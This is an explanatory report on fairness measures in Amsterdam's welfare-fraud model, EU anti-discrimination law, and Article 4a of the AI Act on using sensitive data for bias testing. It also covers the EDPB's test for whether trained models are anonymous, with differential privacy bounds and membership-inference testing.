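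Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and he later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

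Amsterdam then went back to using its caseworkers, whose selections the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that returning to them was also a decision. The caseworkers' bias might have been easier to defend if the city had held them to the same test as the model, but it did not systematically try to correct them.

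### Why the measures conflict

Some of Amsterdam's difficulty was mathematical. In a group of N applicants, let p be the base rate, the share who warrant investigation. The false negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of those people the model fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else it flags. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are correct.

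1. The model correctly flags N · p · (1 − FNR) people.
2. It wrongly flags N · (1 − p) · FPR people.
3. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore N · (1 − p) · FPR = N · p · (1 − FNR) · (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Dividing both sides by N · (1 − p) gives:

FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, only the first term differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose precision is 0.6 and the miss rate is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 300 people warrant investigation. The model finds 210 of them and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second group, 100 people warrant investigation. The model finds 70 of them and wrongly flags about 47 of the other 900, a rate of about 5%.

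An engineer could lower the first group's false positive rate to match the second's without changing the first group's precision, but the model would then miss about 82% of that group's cases. Lowering precision in the second group would also equalize the rates, but it would cause more needless investigations there.

Meding credits Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) with discovering that such measures are incompatible. Chouldechova's version uses the formula above. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a related result for risk scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 warrant investigation. If a score is calibrated in both groups, the groups' average scores will generally differ among people who warrant investigation, among those who do not, or both.

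The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, and it is small if they differ only slightly. It also disappears if the model predicts perfectly. The formula requires only that the model never flags anyone wrongly, because precision is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

In the data for Amsterdam's first model, the base rates were 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. This difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The model was more precise for them, which reduced the ratio, but it also missed fewer of their cases, which raised the ratio to 1.70. These base rates describe people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, so they may be a poor guide to the rates among applicants in general.

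The result rules out perfect equality on all the measures at once, but a city that starts with a poor model can often reduce bias on several of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in claiming that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. A model that made no mistakes would have no gap in false positive rates or false discovery rates, though it would still flag the two groups at different rates if their base rates differed.

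### What a court would compare

Neither the city's test nor the journalists' could establish whether Smart Check was legal. To decide that, a court would have to apply the law on indirect discrimination. The AI Act's duty to examine bias would not have determined which measure of bias to use. Weerts identifies four choices that determine how closely a fairness analysis matches the legal test: the outcome, the protected characteristic, the people compared and the threshold.

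The outcome must disadvantage the individual. Weerts considers selection for a fraud check a disadvantage even if it leads to no penalty. On that view, the shares of applicants whom the first model flagged (53% and 35%) matter, as do the smaller shares whom it flagged wrongly.

The EU's racial equality directive covers ethnic origin but not nationality. In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish lender had asked a car buyer for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that country of birth alone did not establish ethnic origin, and that indirect discrimination required a disadvantage to a particular ethnic group. Amsterdam's category "non-Western" combines many ethnic groups, so a gap for the whole category might not be enough to establish indirect discrimination. To test each group separately, the city would need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR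 restricts.

The comparison should be between people in comparable situations. Weerts gives the example of fraud checks on small businesses in one sector, where the relevant ethnic composition is that of the sector, not the whole country. For Smart Check, the gap in the share flagged is 18 percentage points, both among all applicants and among only those who did not warrant investigation. But if a court compared only flagged applicants, the Dutch applicants would be the disadvantaged group.

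The Court of Justice has never set a fixed threshold for the gap, and the American four-fifths rule does not apply in the EU. In Seymour-Smith (1999), the Court considered a British rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. CHEZ (2015) concerned a Bulgarian company that put electricity meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district. The Court held that a "particular disadvantage" does not have to be especially serious.

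### Justifying a gap

If a court found a particular disadvantage, the city would have to justify it, which Weerts divides into several questions. Ensuring correct welfare payments would easily count as a legitimate aim. The city would then have to show that the model was effective, and the pilot suggested that it was not. An ineffective selection method that disadvantages a protected group is illegal discrimination, so the pilot's poor results were also a legal problem.

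The model would also have to be necessary, meaning that no reasonable alternative would disadvantage the group less. An alternative can count as reasonable even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. This test is stricter for the city than the one the US Justice Department proposes for employers, which requires an alternative to be equally effective. Finally, the court would weigh the benefits against the harm. The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, made a similar argument in March 2022, writing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that using the algorithm was therefore "disproportionate".

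An engineer could not look up a numerical answer to any of these questions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) conclude in *Why fairness cannot be automated* that software cannot perform the legal test. European judges choose the groups, the comparison and the size of gap that matters case by case, often without statistics. The researchers value this flexibility because it lets courts respond to the circumstances, and a developer who built one answer into a system would take that decision away from the courts.

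Judges' intuition may not be enough to recognise discrimination by an algorithm. People can often see that a headscarf ban will affect Muslim women, but nobody can easily see whom a combination of 15 inputs will disadvantage. Wachter and colleagues therefore want developers to give courts a standard set of statistics and let the courts decide.

### Conditional demographic disparity

The measure they propose, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people who got the bad outcome with its share of those who did not. It does so separately for people who are alike in some relevant way. In this invented example, a model flags some of the applications from 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch people, and the condition is whether they have claimed benefits before.

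| | Dutch flagged | Non-Dutch flagged | Non-Dutch share of flagged | Non-Dutch share of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed before | 80 of 200 | 240 of 600 | 75% | 75% |
| Never claimed | 80 of 800 | 40 of 400 | 33% | 33% |
| Everyone | 160 of 1,000 | 280 of 1,000 | 64% | 46% |

Overall, non-Dutch people are overrepresented by 18 percentage points among those flagged. Within each row of similar applicants, the disparity is zero, so previous claims explain the whole gap. The city still has to justify using previous claims, and a court might not accept the justification if non-Dutch people have claimed more often because employers discriminate against them.

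Weerts reports that researchers generally consider conditional measures, when properly set up, the closest match to the Court's test, but does not accept any metric as a substitute for it. The main difficulty is choosing the conditions. An analyst who adds enough of them can make almost any gap disappear, and each one leaves fewer people to compare.

Shares can also be hard to interpret because they depend on the size of each group. Suppose a model flags 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 20% of Dutch ones. If each group has 500 people, the non-Dutch share is 67% among those flagged and 43% among the rest, a disparity of 24 points. If there are 50 non-Dutch and 950 Dutch applicants, the disparity is only 6 points, although the model flags each group at the same rate as before. A fixed limit on the disparity would therefore protect small minorities least.

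Conditional measures do not avoid the conflict in Amsterdam's data either. Weerts points out that an analyst can condition on the true outcome, comparing people who broke the rules with each other and people who did not with each other. This amounts to comparing error rates, and equal error rates conflict with equal precision whenever base rates differ. The comparison also requires reliable labels, and a city that investigates only suspicious applications does not have them for the rest.

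For the report, Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. They described weighing a model's benefits against its harm as one of their hardest tasks. Several thought developers should not have to make that decision, and had the impression that organisations sometimes left too much of it to them. Amsterdam's councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after its developers had chosen the fairness measure and reweighted the data.

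## Using sensitive data to test for bias: Article 4a of the AI Act

Amsterdam could test its model for bias by nationality, but testing for bias against people of Turkish origin would have required special category data, which the GDPR generally forbids a city or bank to process. According to van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, the EU's equality directives protect six characteristics. Four of them (disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation) are also special category data, so testing for bias on them raises the same conflict.

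A model that does not use ethnicity can still be biased if its other inputs act as a proxy for it. In an example that van Bekkum adapts from a Dutch audit, a government agency looks for students who collect the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. Its model uses each student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. The agency can check for a proxy by trying to predict students' ethnicity from these inputs, but it needs to know the ethnicity of at least some students. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode are a poor substitute because they describe everyone in an area, not only the students who receive grants.

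The GDPR allows the processing of sensitive data with explicit consent, but consent has to be freely given, and a loan applicant may well suspect that refusing to answer will count against them. The GDPR also lets a law permit the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Before the AI Act, van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that permitted this for testing AI systems.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

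The AI Act of 2024 included such a law in Article 10(5), which allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data where strictly necessary for the examination of bias that Article 10 requires. The paragraph was due to apply on 2 August 2026 but never took effect, because the European Union published an amending regulation on 24 July that deleted it and moved its contents to a new Article 4a.

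Article 4a(1) repeats the old permission and its six conditions almost word for word, and Article 4a(2) extends the permission to other organisations. The regulation's preamble says Article 4a should apply from the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, so that providers can look for bias before the high-risk duties begin. So the invented bank can already collect ethnicity data to test its credit model, although it does not have to examine the model for bias until December 2027.

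### The six conditions

The conditions apply together, and on top of the GDPR's ordinary rules.

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. The bank has to assess these substitutes before it collects anything, but the article does not say how much worse a substitute must be before the bank can reject it.
- (b) The bank limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation. An engineer could store ethnicity in a separate table under random codes, keep the key elsewhere, and let the testing program read the table but not the program that scores applicants. Pseudonymisation is the only method the article names, so it is unclear whether "state-of-the-art" ever requires differential privacy.
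- (c) Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the bank controls and documents their access. In practice this means individual accounts and a log of every query.
- (d) The data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". Read literally, this stops the bank from giving the records to an outside auditor of the kind that New York requires, and it causes trouble for banks that train a model together. The article does not define "other parties", so a contractor working on the bank's own computers may or may not be one.
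- (e) The bank deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion has to reach backups and test files too. Without a threshold for an acceptable gap, though, nobody can say exactly when a bias is "corrected", and after deletion nobody can repeat the test. A careful bank would keep the totals and the code.
- (f) The bank's GDPR records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

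Condition (f) assumes that a company keeps such records. According to Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, the European Parliament voted on 24 November 2026 to excuse companies with up to 1,000 employees from some of this record-keeping, but the Council still has to approve the change. The exemption would not cover processing that is likely to put people at high risk, so it would probably not help a company that collects data on its customers' ethnicity.

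### What the second paragraph adds

Van Bekkum argues that the old exception had three main weaknesses. It covered only providers, not deployers, and only bias in the data sets, not in the algorithm's design or use. The Act also did not specify which biases providers had to remove.

Article 4a(2) deals with the first of these weaknesses and part of the second. It applies to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. One example of these other systems is the matching algorithm of Breeze, a Dutch dating app, which disadvantaged some ethnic groups. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in 2023 that the company was both allowed and required to adjust the algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not high-risk, so Article 10(5) would not have let the company process ethnicity data for this purpose, but Article 4a(2) can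 allow it.

The second paragraph permits processing that is strictly necessary to find and correct biases likely to cause the harms listed in Article 10(2)(f), and it also does not mention training data. For a provider of a high-risk system, the permission is still tied to Article 10 and its data sets. As a provider, the invented bank may use ethnicity data to examine its loan records, and as a deployer it may apparently also use the data to examine its approvals. Oddly, a software firm that only sells credit models has only the narrower permission, and condition (d) prevents its customers from sending it the ethnicity data they collect.

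The paragraph ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias, so a deployer can decide not to test. It may have good reason not to, because a company that finds a gap of 15 points has to record why it looked, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might later ask to see the result.

The lack of a duty to test also weakens the legal basis for testing voluntarily. Under the GDPR, processing special category data requires an ordinary lawful basis as well as an exception for such data. For the old Article 10(5), van Bekkum considered a legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 requires providers to examine their data. A deployer under Article 4a(2) has no such obligation, and until December 2027 the provider of a credit model arguably has none either. Without an obligation, a company would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which gives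 people a right to object. If enough of them object, the sample may no longer represent the applicants.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

The European Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025 with weaker wording. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in January 2026 with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They supported the extension in principle but asked for several changes.

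| Request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Require "strict" necessity for everyone; the draft said "necessary" for high-risk providers and "necessary and proportionate" for others | Both paragraphs say "strictly necessary" |
| Cover only the kinds of bias listed in Article 10(2)(f) | The second paragraph repeats that list |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow processing only if the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious" | No such phrase; the bias must be "likely" to cause one of the listed harms |
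| Give examples of systems that are not high-risk but justify the processing | One example in the preamble: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
| Clarify whether "may" creates a duty to test | The text says that it does not |

The data protection authorities got most of what they wanted, but not the phrase about serious risk. Its absence matters most for ordinary software. A music service could argue that its recommendations are likely to affect fundamental rights, and neither the article nor the preamble sets a minimum level of harm for that argument to succeed. The authorities expect to be the main supervisors of this processing, so they will probably have to set that minimum themselves.

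They may do so in joint guidelines with the Commission on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In June 2026, Roccia's *A view from Brussels* reported that the guidelines would cover bias detection and could be final by the end of the year. Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education company Blackboard, told the same conference that the balance between the two laws "isn't quite right yet".

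### How many people "strictly necessary" means

In other privacy cases, EU judges have interpreted strict necessity to mean that a measure must be the least intrusive one that still achieves its purpose, and that its limits must be precise. Van Bekkum takes this to favour testing for bias on a subsample rather than the full data set, and mentions power analysis, the statistical method for finding the smallest sufficient sample.

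Suppose a lender selects 20% of its minority applicants and 30% of its majority applicants for a cheap loan, and tests a sample of each. The 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / n₁ + 0.3 × 0.7 / n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of minority and majority applicants in the sample. With 100 and 1,000 people, the margin is about 8 points, so a measured gap of 10 points is probably real. With 50 and 1,000, it is about 11 points, and the lender cannot tell the gap from zero. Adding majority applicants barely helps. Even with 10,000 of them and 100 minority applicants, the margin is still about 8 points.

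With a sample of 100 minority applicants, the test will miss a true gap of 10 points about one time in three, because the measured gap varies from sample to sample. Researchers commonly want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The lender cannot identify minority applicants in advance, so it has to ask everyone in a random sample. The table shows how many people it must ask, assuming that all of them answer and that it selects 30% of majority applicants.

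| True gap | Minority is 10% of applicants | Minority is 2% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 530 | 2,300 |
| 10 points | 1,440 | 6,450 |
| 5 points | 6,620 | 30,100 |

The amount of data that is strictly necessary therefore depends on the smallest gap the lender needs to detect. If the law tolerated gaps below 15 points, a lender that asked 6,620 people would have collected about twelve times as much sensitive data as it needed. But if a 5-point gap could be unlawful, a lender that asked 530 people would have risked their privacy on a test that would usually miss that gap. EU law doesn't set a minimum unlawful gap, so a lender can defend almost any sample size by choosing a gap that requires it.

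Each further comparison also requires a larger sample. To test minority women separately, a lender needs about as many of them as it previously needed minority applicants overall, so it has to ask roughly twice as many people.

### Adding privacy noise

The lender may want to show the result to people who are not allowed to see the data. It can protect the individuals in the sample by adding Laplace noise to the number selected in each group, as in the earlier example of published error rates. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, which is 2.8 percentage points of the selection rate for a group of 50 and 0.14 for a group of 1,000.

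The next table combines the two sources of error. It gives the approximate 95% margin of error on the gap, in percentage points, for a sample with 1,000 majority applicants.

| Minority applicants in the sample | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 13 | 61 |
| 100 | 8 | 9 | 31 |
| 300 | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At ε = 1, the noise adds much less error than sampling does, so a lender has little reason to publish exact counts, but the noise at ε = 0.1 makes the test useless for small groups.

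Adding noise also conflicts with data minimisation, because stronger protection for each person requires sensitive data about more people. To match the margin of error it had with 100 minority applicants and no noise, the lender needs about 111 at ε = 1 and more than 400 at ε = 0.1. Article 4a requires both state-of-the-art privacy measures and as little data as possible, but it does not specify which takes priority.

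### Substitutes for the real data

Condition (a) names synthetic data, which are artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones. To generate records that represent its applicants, a lender needs a representative sample of real people that includes their ethnicity, so van Bekkum expects that providers will need the exception even to produce synthetic data. Synthetic records can also count as personal data if someone can link them to a real person, although condition (a) seems to be written on the assumption that they cannot.

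Synthetic data can make a test look more precise than it is. Suppose the lender has real data on 50 minority and 1,000 majority applicants and uses them to generate 5,000 artificial applicants from each group. The formula above would give a margin of 1.7 points. The true margin is still at least 11 points, because all the generator's information about minority applicants comes from those 50. If the generator smooths over rare patterns, it may also shrink the gap the lender is looking for.

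Anonymised data are more useful for detecting bias than for correcting it. A table showing how many people were selected and rejected in each of two groups is enough to calculate the gap in selection rates. But someone has to process the ethnicity data to make the table, and a cell with only one or two people may identify them. Many corrections, such as Amsterdam's reweighting, need each applicant's group and not just totals.

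Many organisations infer ethnicity from names or addresses instead of asking. In one hypothetical sample, a tool that recognises 80% of minority applicants and mistakes 5% of majority applicants for minority ones classifies about 94% of people correctly.

| | True groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minority selected | 20 of 100 (20%) | 31 of 130 (24%) |
| Majority selected | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 289 of 970 (30%) |
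| Gap | 10 points | 6 points |

The tool makes the gap look two-fifths smaller than it is, because 50 of the 130 people it labels as minority belong to the majority. The remaining 6-point gap is within the margin of error.

This example assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. If they are related, inference can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose the tool relies on addresses and the lender rejects most people from poor districts, whatever their ethnicity. The majority applicants whom the tool mislabels will mostly live in those districts, and the minority applicants it misses will mostly live elsewhere. If the lender selected 8 of the 50 mislabelled people and 6 of the 20 missed ones, the inferred gap would be 14 points instead of 10. The lender could correct for these errors if it knew how often they occurred in each group, but measuring that requires real ethnicity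 data. Van Bekkum makes the same objection to a method whose developers say it needs no sensitive data.

Inferring ethnic origin may not avoid the GDPR either. The regulation protects data "revealing" ethnic origin, and the guesses are made to reveal it. People may also have more reason to object than if the lender had asked them, since they cannot correct a wrong guess or decline to answer.

Self-reported ethnicity also contains errors. The categories differ between countries, and a person may answer differently depending on the question. Scholars disagree about whether to let people define their own ethnicity or to apply fixed criteria. Van Bekkum finds both approaches compatible with human rights but knows of no established best practice. A court might prefer one measure when examining how a lender treats people the lender perceives as foreign, and another when examining how those people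 see themselves.

Another option is to use a trusted third party that already holds the data, such as a national statistics office. The office could match its records to the lender's decisions and return only totals. Van Bekkum reads the exception as allowing a provider to receive anonymised data from such a source, but not to set up a data-sharing platform. This avoids collecting new data on ethnicity. If the office already knows everyone's ethnicity, it can sample about 290 people from each group, which would be enough to detect a 10-point gap. The lender would have to ask 1,440 people. However, the office still has to learn who applied for a loan and what the lender decided.

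Encrypted computation can reduce what each side learns. In one version, the statistics office writes a 1 for each minority applicant and a 0 for everyone else, then encrypts every digit with a method that lets the lender add the digits without decrypting them. The lender adds up the encrypted digits of the applicants it selected and sends back the encrypted total, without ever seeing anyone's ethnicity. The office decrypts the total and learns how many minority applicants the lender selected, but not which ones.

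The total is exact, so encryption adds no statistical error, although faulty matching between the two sets of records can. But a lender that asked for the total for a single applicant would learn that person's ethnicity, so the office has to refuse requests about small groups or add noise. It is also uncertain whether sending encrypted ethnicity data to a lender that cannot read them would count as transmitting them to another party. A court that read condition (d) literally could rule out this method, even though it is one of the safer ones.

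### The fear of misuse

The EDPB and EDPS worry mainly that companies will use bias testing as an excuse to collect data they otherwise could not. Conditions (b) and (e) forbid a lender from keeping its customers' ethnicity for marketing, but the lender writes the records that explain why it needed the data. An authority reading those records would find it hard to dispute the sample size when no one has defined how large a gap between groups matters. Even an honest lender creates a file that criminals could steal, and the risk grows the longer it keeps the file.

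The two bodies still accept the exception, because undetected bias may harm more people than the test does. But the people who bear the risk may not benefit, since the lender tests the data of this year's applicants and any improvement goes mostly to applicants in later years. The risk also falls unevenly between groups. A lender with 2,000 applicants, 100 of them from a minority, can leave half of the majority out of its test with almost no loss of precision. It needs the data of all 100 minority applicants, however, so data minimisation mainly protects the majority.

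van Bekkum supports the exception as one of the first attempts by any legislature to balance data protection against non-discrimination in AI, and suggests that better access to sensitive data might have prevented many past scandals. Amsterdam's experience supports this only in part, because the city's data on sex and nationality revealed its model's bias but not how to remove it or how much would have been acceptable.

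Legislators are also considering another exception. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* describe a proposal to let AI providers process "residual" special category data, under specific conditions, while developing and operating their systems. A lender that asks applicants about their ethnicity would probably still need Article 4a, because data it collects deliberately are hardly residual.

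## When a trained model counts as anonymous: the European data protection board's 2024 opinion

Under Article 4a, a bank that uses ethnicity data to correct its credit model must delete the data afterwards. But the model stays in use and may retain information about the people in its training data. If someone could recover information about an identifiable borrower from the model, the model itself contains personal data and the GDPR applies to it. The bank then needs a lawful basis to store, use or sell the model, and borrowers could ask the bank to erase their data from it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR still covers the training and each new applicant's data, but not the model.

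Anonymity also matters when a model was trained illegally. Suppose the invented bank trained its model on records it had no right to use, then sold the model to another lender. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish data protection authority, the buyer should check how the seller obtained the training data if the model still contains personal data. If the model is anonymous, the seller's breach should not affect the buyer's right to use it, so developers have a strong reason to claim anonymity.

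### The test

Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. A credit model is meant to make predictions about new people, but the EDPB warns that information about the old ones may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. It therefore wants authorities to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

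- that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model, even if only as a probable guess
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the time and money an attack would take, the available technology, and what other information an attacker could get. A public model needs to resist more kinds of attack than one that only a bank's employees can use. But the bank cannot rely entirely on restricting access, because the assessment must also cover unintended disclosure, such as theft of the model.

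The opinion tells authorities to follow the latest guidelines on anonymisation, which at the time dated from 2014. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would replace them. Comments on the draft are due by 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from it. Inference matters most for models, because they usually have no separate records to isolate or link.

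In one of the draft's examples, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often default, and applies this to a new applicant. The inference may harm the applicant, but it doesn't count against the records' anonymity because it comes from a general pattern, not from the applicant's own data.

### The evidence a developer needs

The opinion lists evidence that authorities can consider. The right-hand column applies it to the invented bank.

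| Area | What authorities examine | What the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Whether the developer limited the personal data it collected | It left out accounts that closed decades ago |
| Preparation | Pseudonymisation, minimisation and filtering | It removed names and account numbers |
| Training | Methods that make people harder to identify, including differential privacy | It used DP-SGD and recorded ε, δ and the unit |
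| Outputs | Limits on what queries reveal | The model returns a risk band and not an exact score |
| Analysis | Audits and code reviews | An outsider checked the code that adds noise |
| Testing | Which attacks the developer tried, how often and how well | It ran membership inference and extraction attacks |

Documentation should also include the ratio of training data to parameters. A model with 15 parameters trained on 1,500 borrowers' records has little room to store individual records, while one with a million parameters could memorise many of them.

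None of these items is conclusive, and the EDPB accepts other methods that protect people equally well. But if an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the bank took effective measures, it can find that the bank breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model.

### Whose point of view counts

A model might be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, concerned the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks in the EU. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some pseudonymised comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and several people complained that the SRB had not told them about this.

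The Court ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments.

The ruling's reasoning probably extends to AI models, although the case did not concern them. A lender that buys the bank's model may have no realistic way to learn anything about past borrowers, while the bank still has their files. The model could then be anonymous for the buyer but not for the bank.

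The draft guidelines limit this argument. If the buyer is likely to pass the model to someone who could identify borrowers, the model is personal data for the buyer too. The buyer's lack of expertise does little to support the case for anonymity if the buyer could easily hire a specialist. A contract that forbids attacks on the model can support that case, but the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

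### What ε guarantees

The draft guidelines suggest deciding whether an inference depends on someone's data by comparing what an attacker could infer with and without that person's records. Differential privacy is based on almost the same comparison and limits the difference.

Suppose an attacker studies the trained model and guesses whether Maria's record was in the training data. Let S be the set of models that would lead the attacker to guess that it was.

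1. If her record was in the data, the probability of a yes is P[M(x) ∈ S]. This is the attack's true positive rate (TPR).
2. If her record was not in the data, the probability of a yes is P[M(x′) ∈ S]. This is the false positive rate (FPR).
3. The definition of differential privacy limits the first probability in terms of the second, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

This limit holds for every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. With a false positive rate of 1%, as in the earlier example, and negligible δ, the true positive rate can be at most 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit rules out almost nothing, since the maximum is 99.97% even with x and x′ swapped in the definition.

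The attacker's confidence that Maria was in the data also depends on what they believed beforehand. When δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. The table shows the highest confidence this allows if the attacker initially thought the chance was 1% or 50%.

| ε | Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | Highest confidence, starting from 1% | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
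|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 55% | 36% | 98% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

These figures assume that the guarantee covers everything about Maria and not just one of her loans.

A large ε can still give good protection against extraction. Suppose the bank trains a language model on customers' letters, and Maria's letter contains a random ten-digit account number. If the model is trained without her letter, an attacker's best guess has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being right. If it is trained with her letter and ε = 8, the chance is at most about 1 in 3.4 million, plus δ. The model could therefore satisfy the EDPB's test for extracting account numbers even though its ε gives no useful limit on membership inference.

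### How attack tests work

The bank can also attack its own model and measure how often it succeeds. Domingo-Ferrer describes LiRA, one of the most effective membership tests, which compares the bank's model with many imitations called shadow models. It works roughly as follows:

1. The tester trains shadow models on similar data, some with Maria's record and some without it.
2. The tester measures how confidently each one predicts whether Maria repaid. Models that have seen her record tend to be more confident.
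3. If the bank's model behaves more like the shadow models that saw her record, the tester guesses that Maria was in its training data.
4. The tester repeats this for many people whose membership is known, and sets the cut-off so that only 1% of non-members get a yes. The result is the share of members who get a yes.

Suppose the test correctly identifies 400 of 10,000 members (4%) and wrongly picks out 100 of 10,000 non-members (1%). If the bank had claimed ε = 1 with negligible δ, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because the true positive rate could then be at most about 2.7% at a 1% false positive rate. A true positive rate of 4% requires an ε of at least ln 4, or about 1.4. A test like this can reveal code that adds too little noise.

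An attack that performs poorly proves much less than one that succeeds. The EDPB notes that passing such tests is evidence only of resistance to the attacks the developer tried. A tester who can see only the model's risk bands may fail where a thief with its parameters would succeed. Even for a single attack, a small test leaves the success rate uncertain. If an extraction attack fails on all 1,000 people in a random sample, the true success rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 people out of 100,000.

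An average can also hide a high risk to a few people. Suppose a membership attack with a false positive rate of 1% identifies 1% of 99,900 ordinary borrowers and 90% of 100 unusual ones. Its overall true positive rate is 1.09%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing, but the model fails the EDPB's test if membership reveals something about those 100 people. Domingo-Ferrer confirms that outliers are easier targets.

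### Why models with a large ε often resist known attacks

Many models with a large ε resist attacks well in tests, partly because ε is calculated for a much stronger attacker than most testers imitate. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every record except Maria's. The usual calculation for DP-SGD also assumes that the attacker can see the noisy result of every training step, and it adds up the worst-case privacy loss over thousands of steps. A real attacker usually sees only the final model and knows only a few facts about Maria.

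DP-SGD limits each record's influence, which also makes memorisation harder, even when there is too little noise for a strong privacy guarantee. Domingo-Ferrer quotes a study of language models in which only differentially private training completely prevented the models from memorising random sequences that the researchers had planted. Simpler remedies, such as stopping training early, were not enough.

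But a review that Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote found that these simpler remedies could balance privacy, accuracy and computation better than differential privacy. One difference between the studies was the attack. The review used a standard attack on ordinary training data, whereas the other study looked for planted random sequences, which are likely to be outliers and therefore easy to find. A developer could therefore make either defence look better by choosing the test.

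If a model has ε = 8 and the best attack finds 1.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, the true risk lies somewhere between 1.3% and 99.97%. The theoretical limit may be far above the true risk, or the attack may be weak, and the test alone cannot show which.

### Whether "insignificant" can be a number

Neither the EDPB's opinion nor its draft guidelines set a maximum for ε or for the success rate of an attack, and NIST's guidance sets no maximum for ε either. One difficulty is that a small ε can show that a model is safe and a successful attack can show that it is unsafe, but a large ε or a failed attack is inconclusive.

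Even ε = 1 may not be small enough. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria was in a set of borrowers who fell behind on their payments, the model could raise that estimate to 73%, which may be enough for a landlord to turn her away. By contrast, if the training data include nearly every adult in the country, learning that Maria is included reveals almost nothing, whatever the value of ε.

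A success rate has a similar problem, because it doesn't measure whether the attacker can tell which guesses are right. In one of the draft's examples, someone uses a company's data to infer its employees' salaries and gets one right, but cannot tell which. The EDPB does not consider this technique effective, because it does not reliably reveal anything about a particular employee. An attack that was right about only one borrower would be more serious if the attacker had good reason to believe the result.

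The legal test also considers the time, cost and effort of identifying someone. The value of ε does not reflect any of these, and an attack's success depends on the tester's resources. An authority could reasonably ask for both ε and attack results, including results for the most exposed borrowers, but it would still have to decide how low the risk must be to count as insignificant.

### How worrying the attacks are

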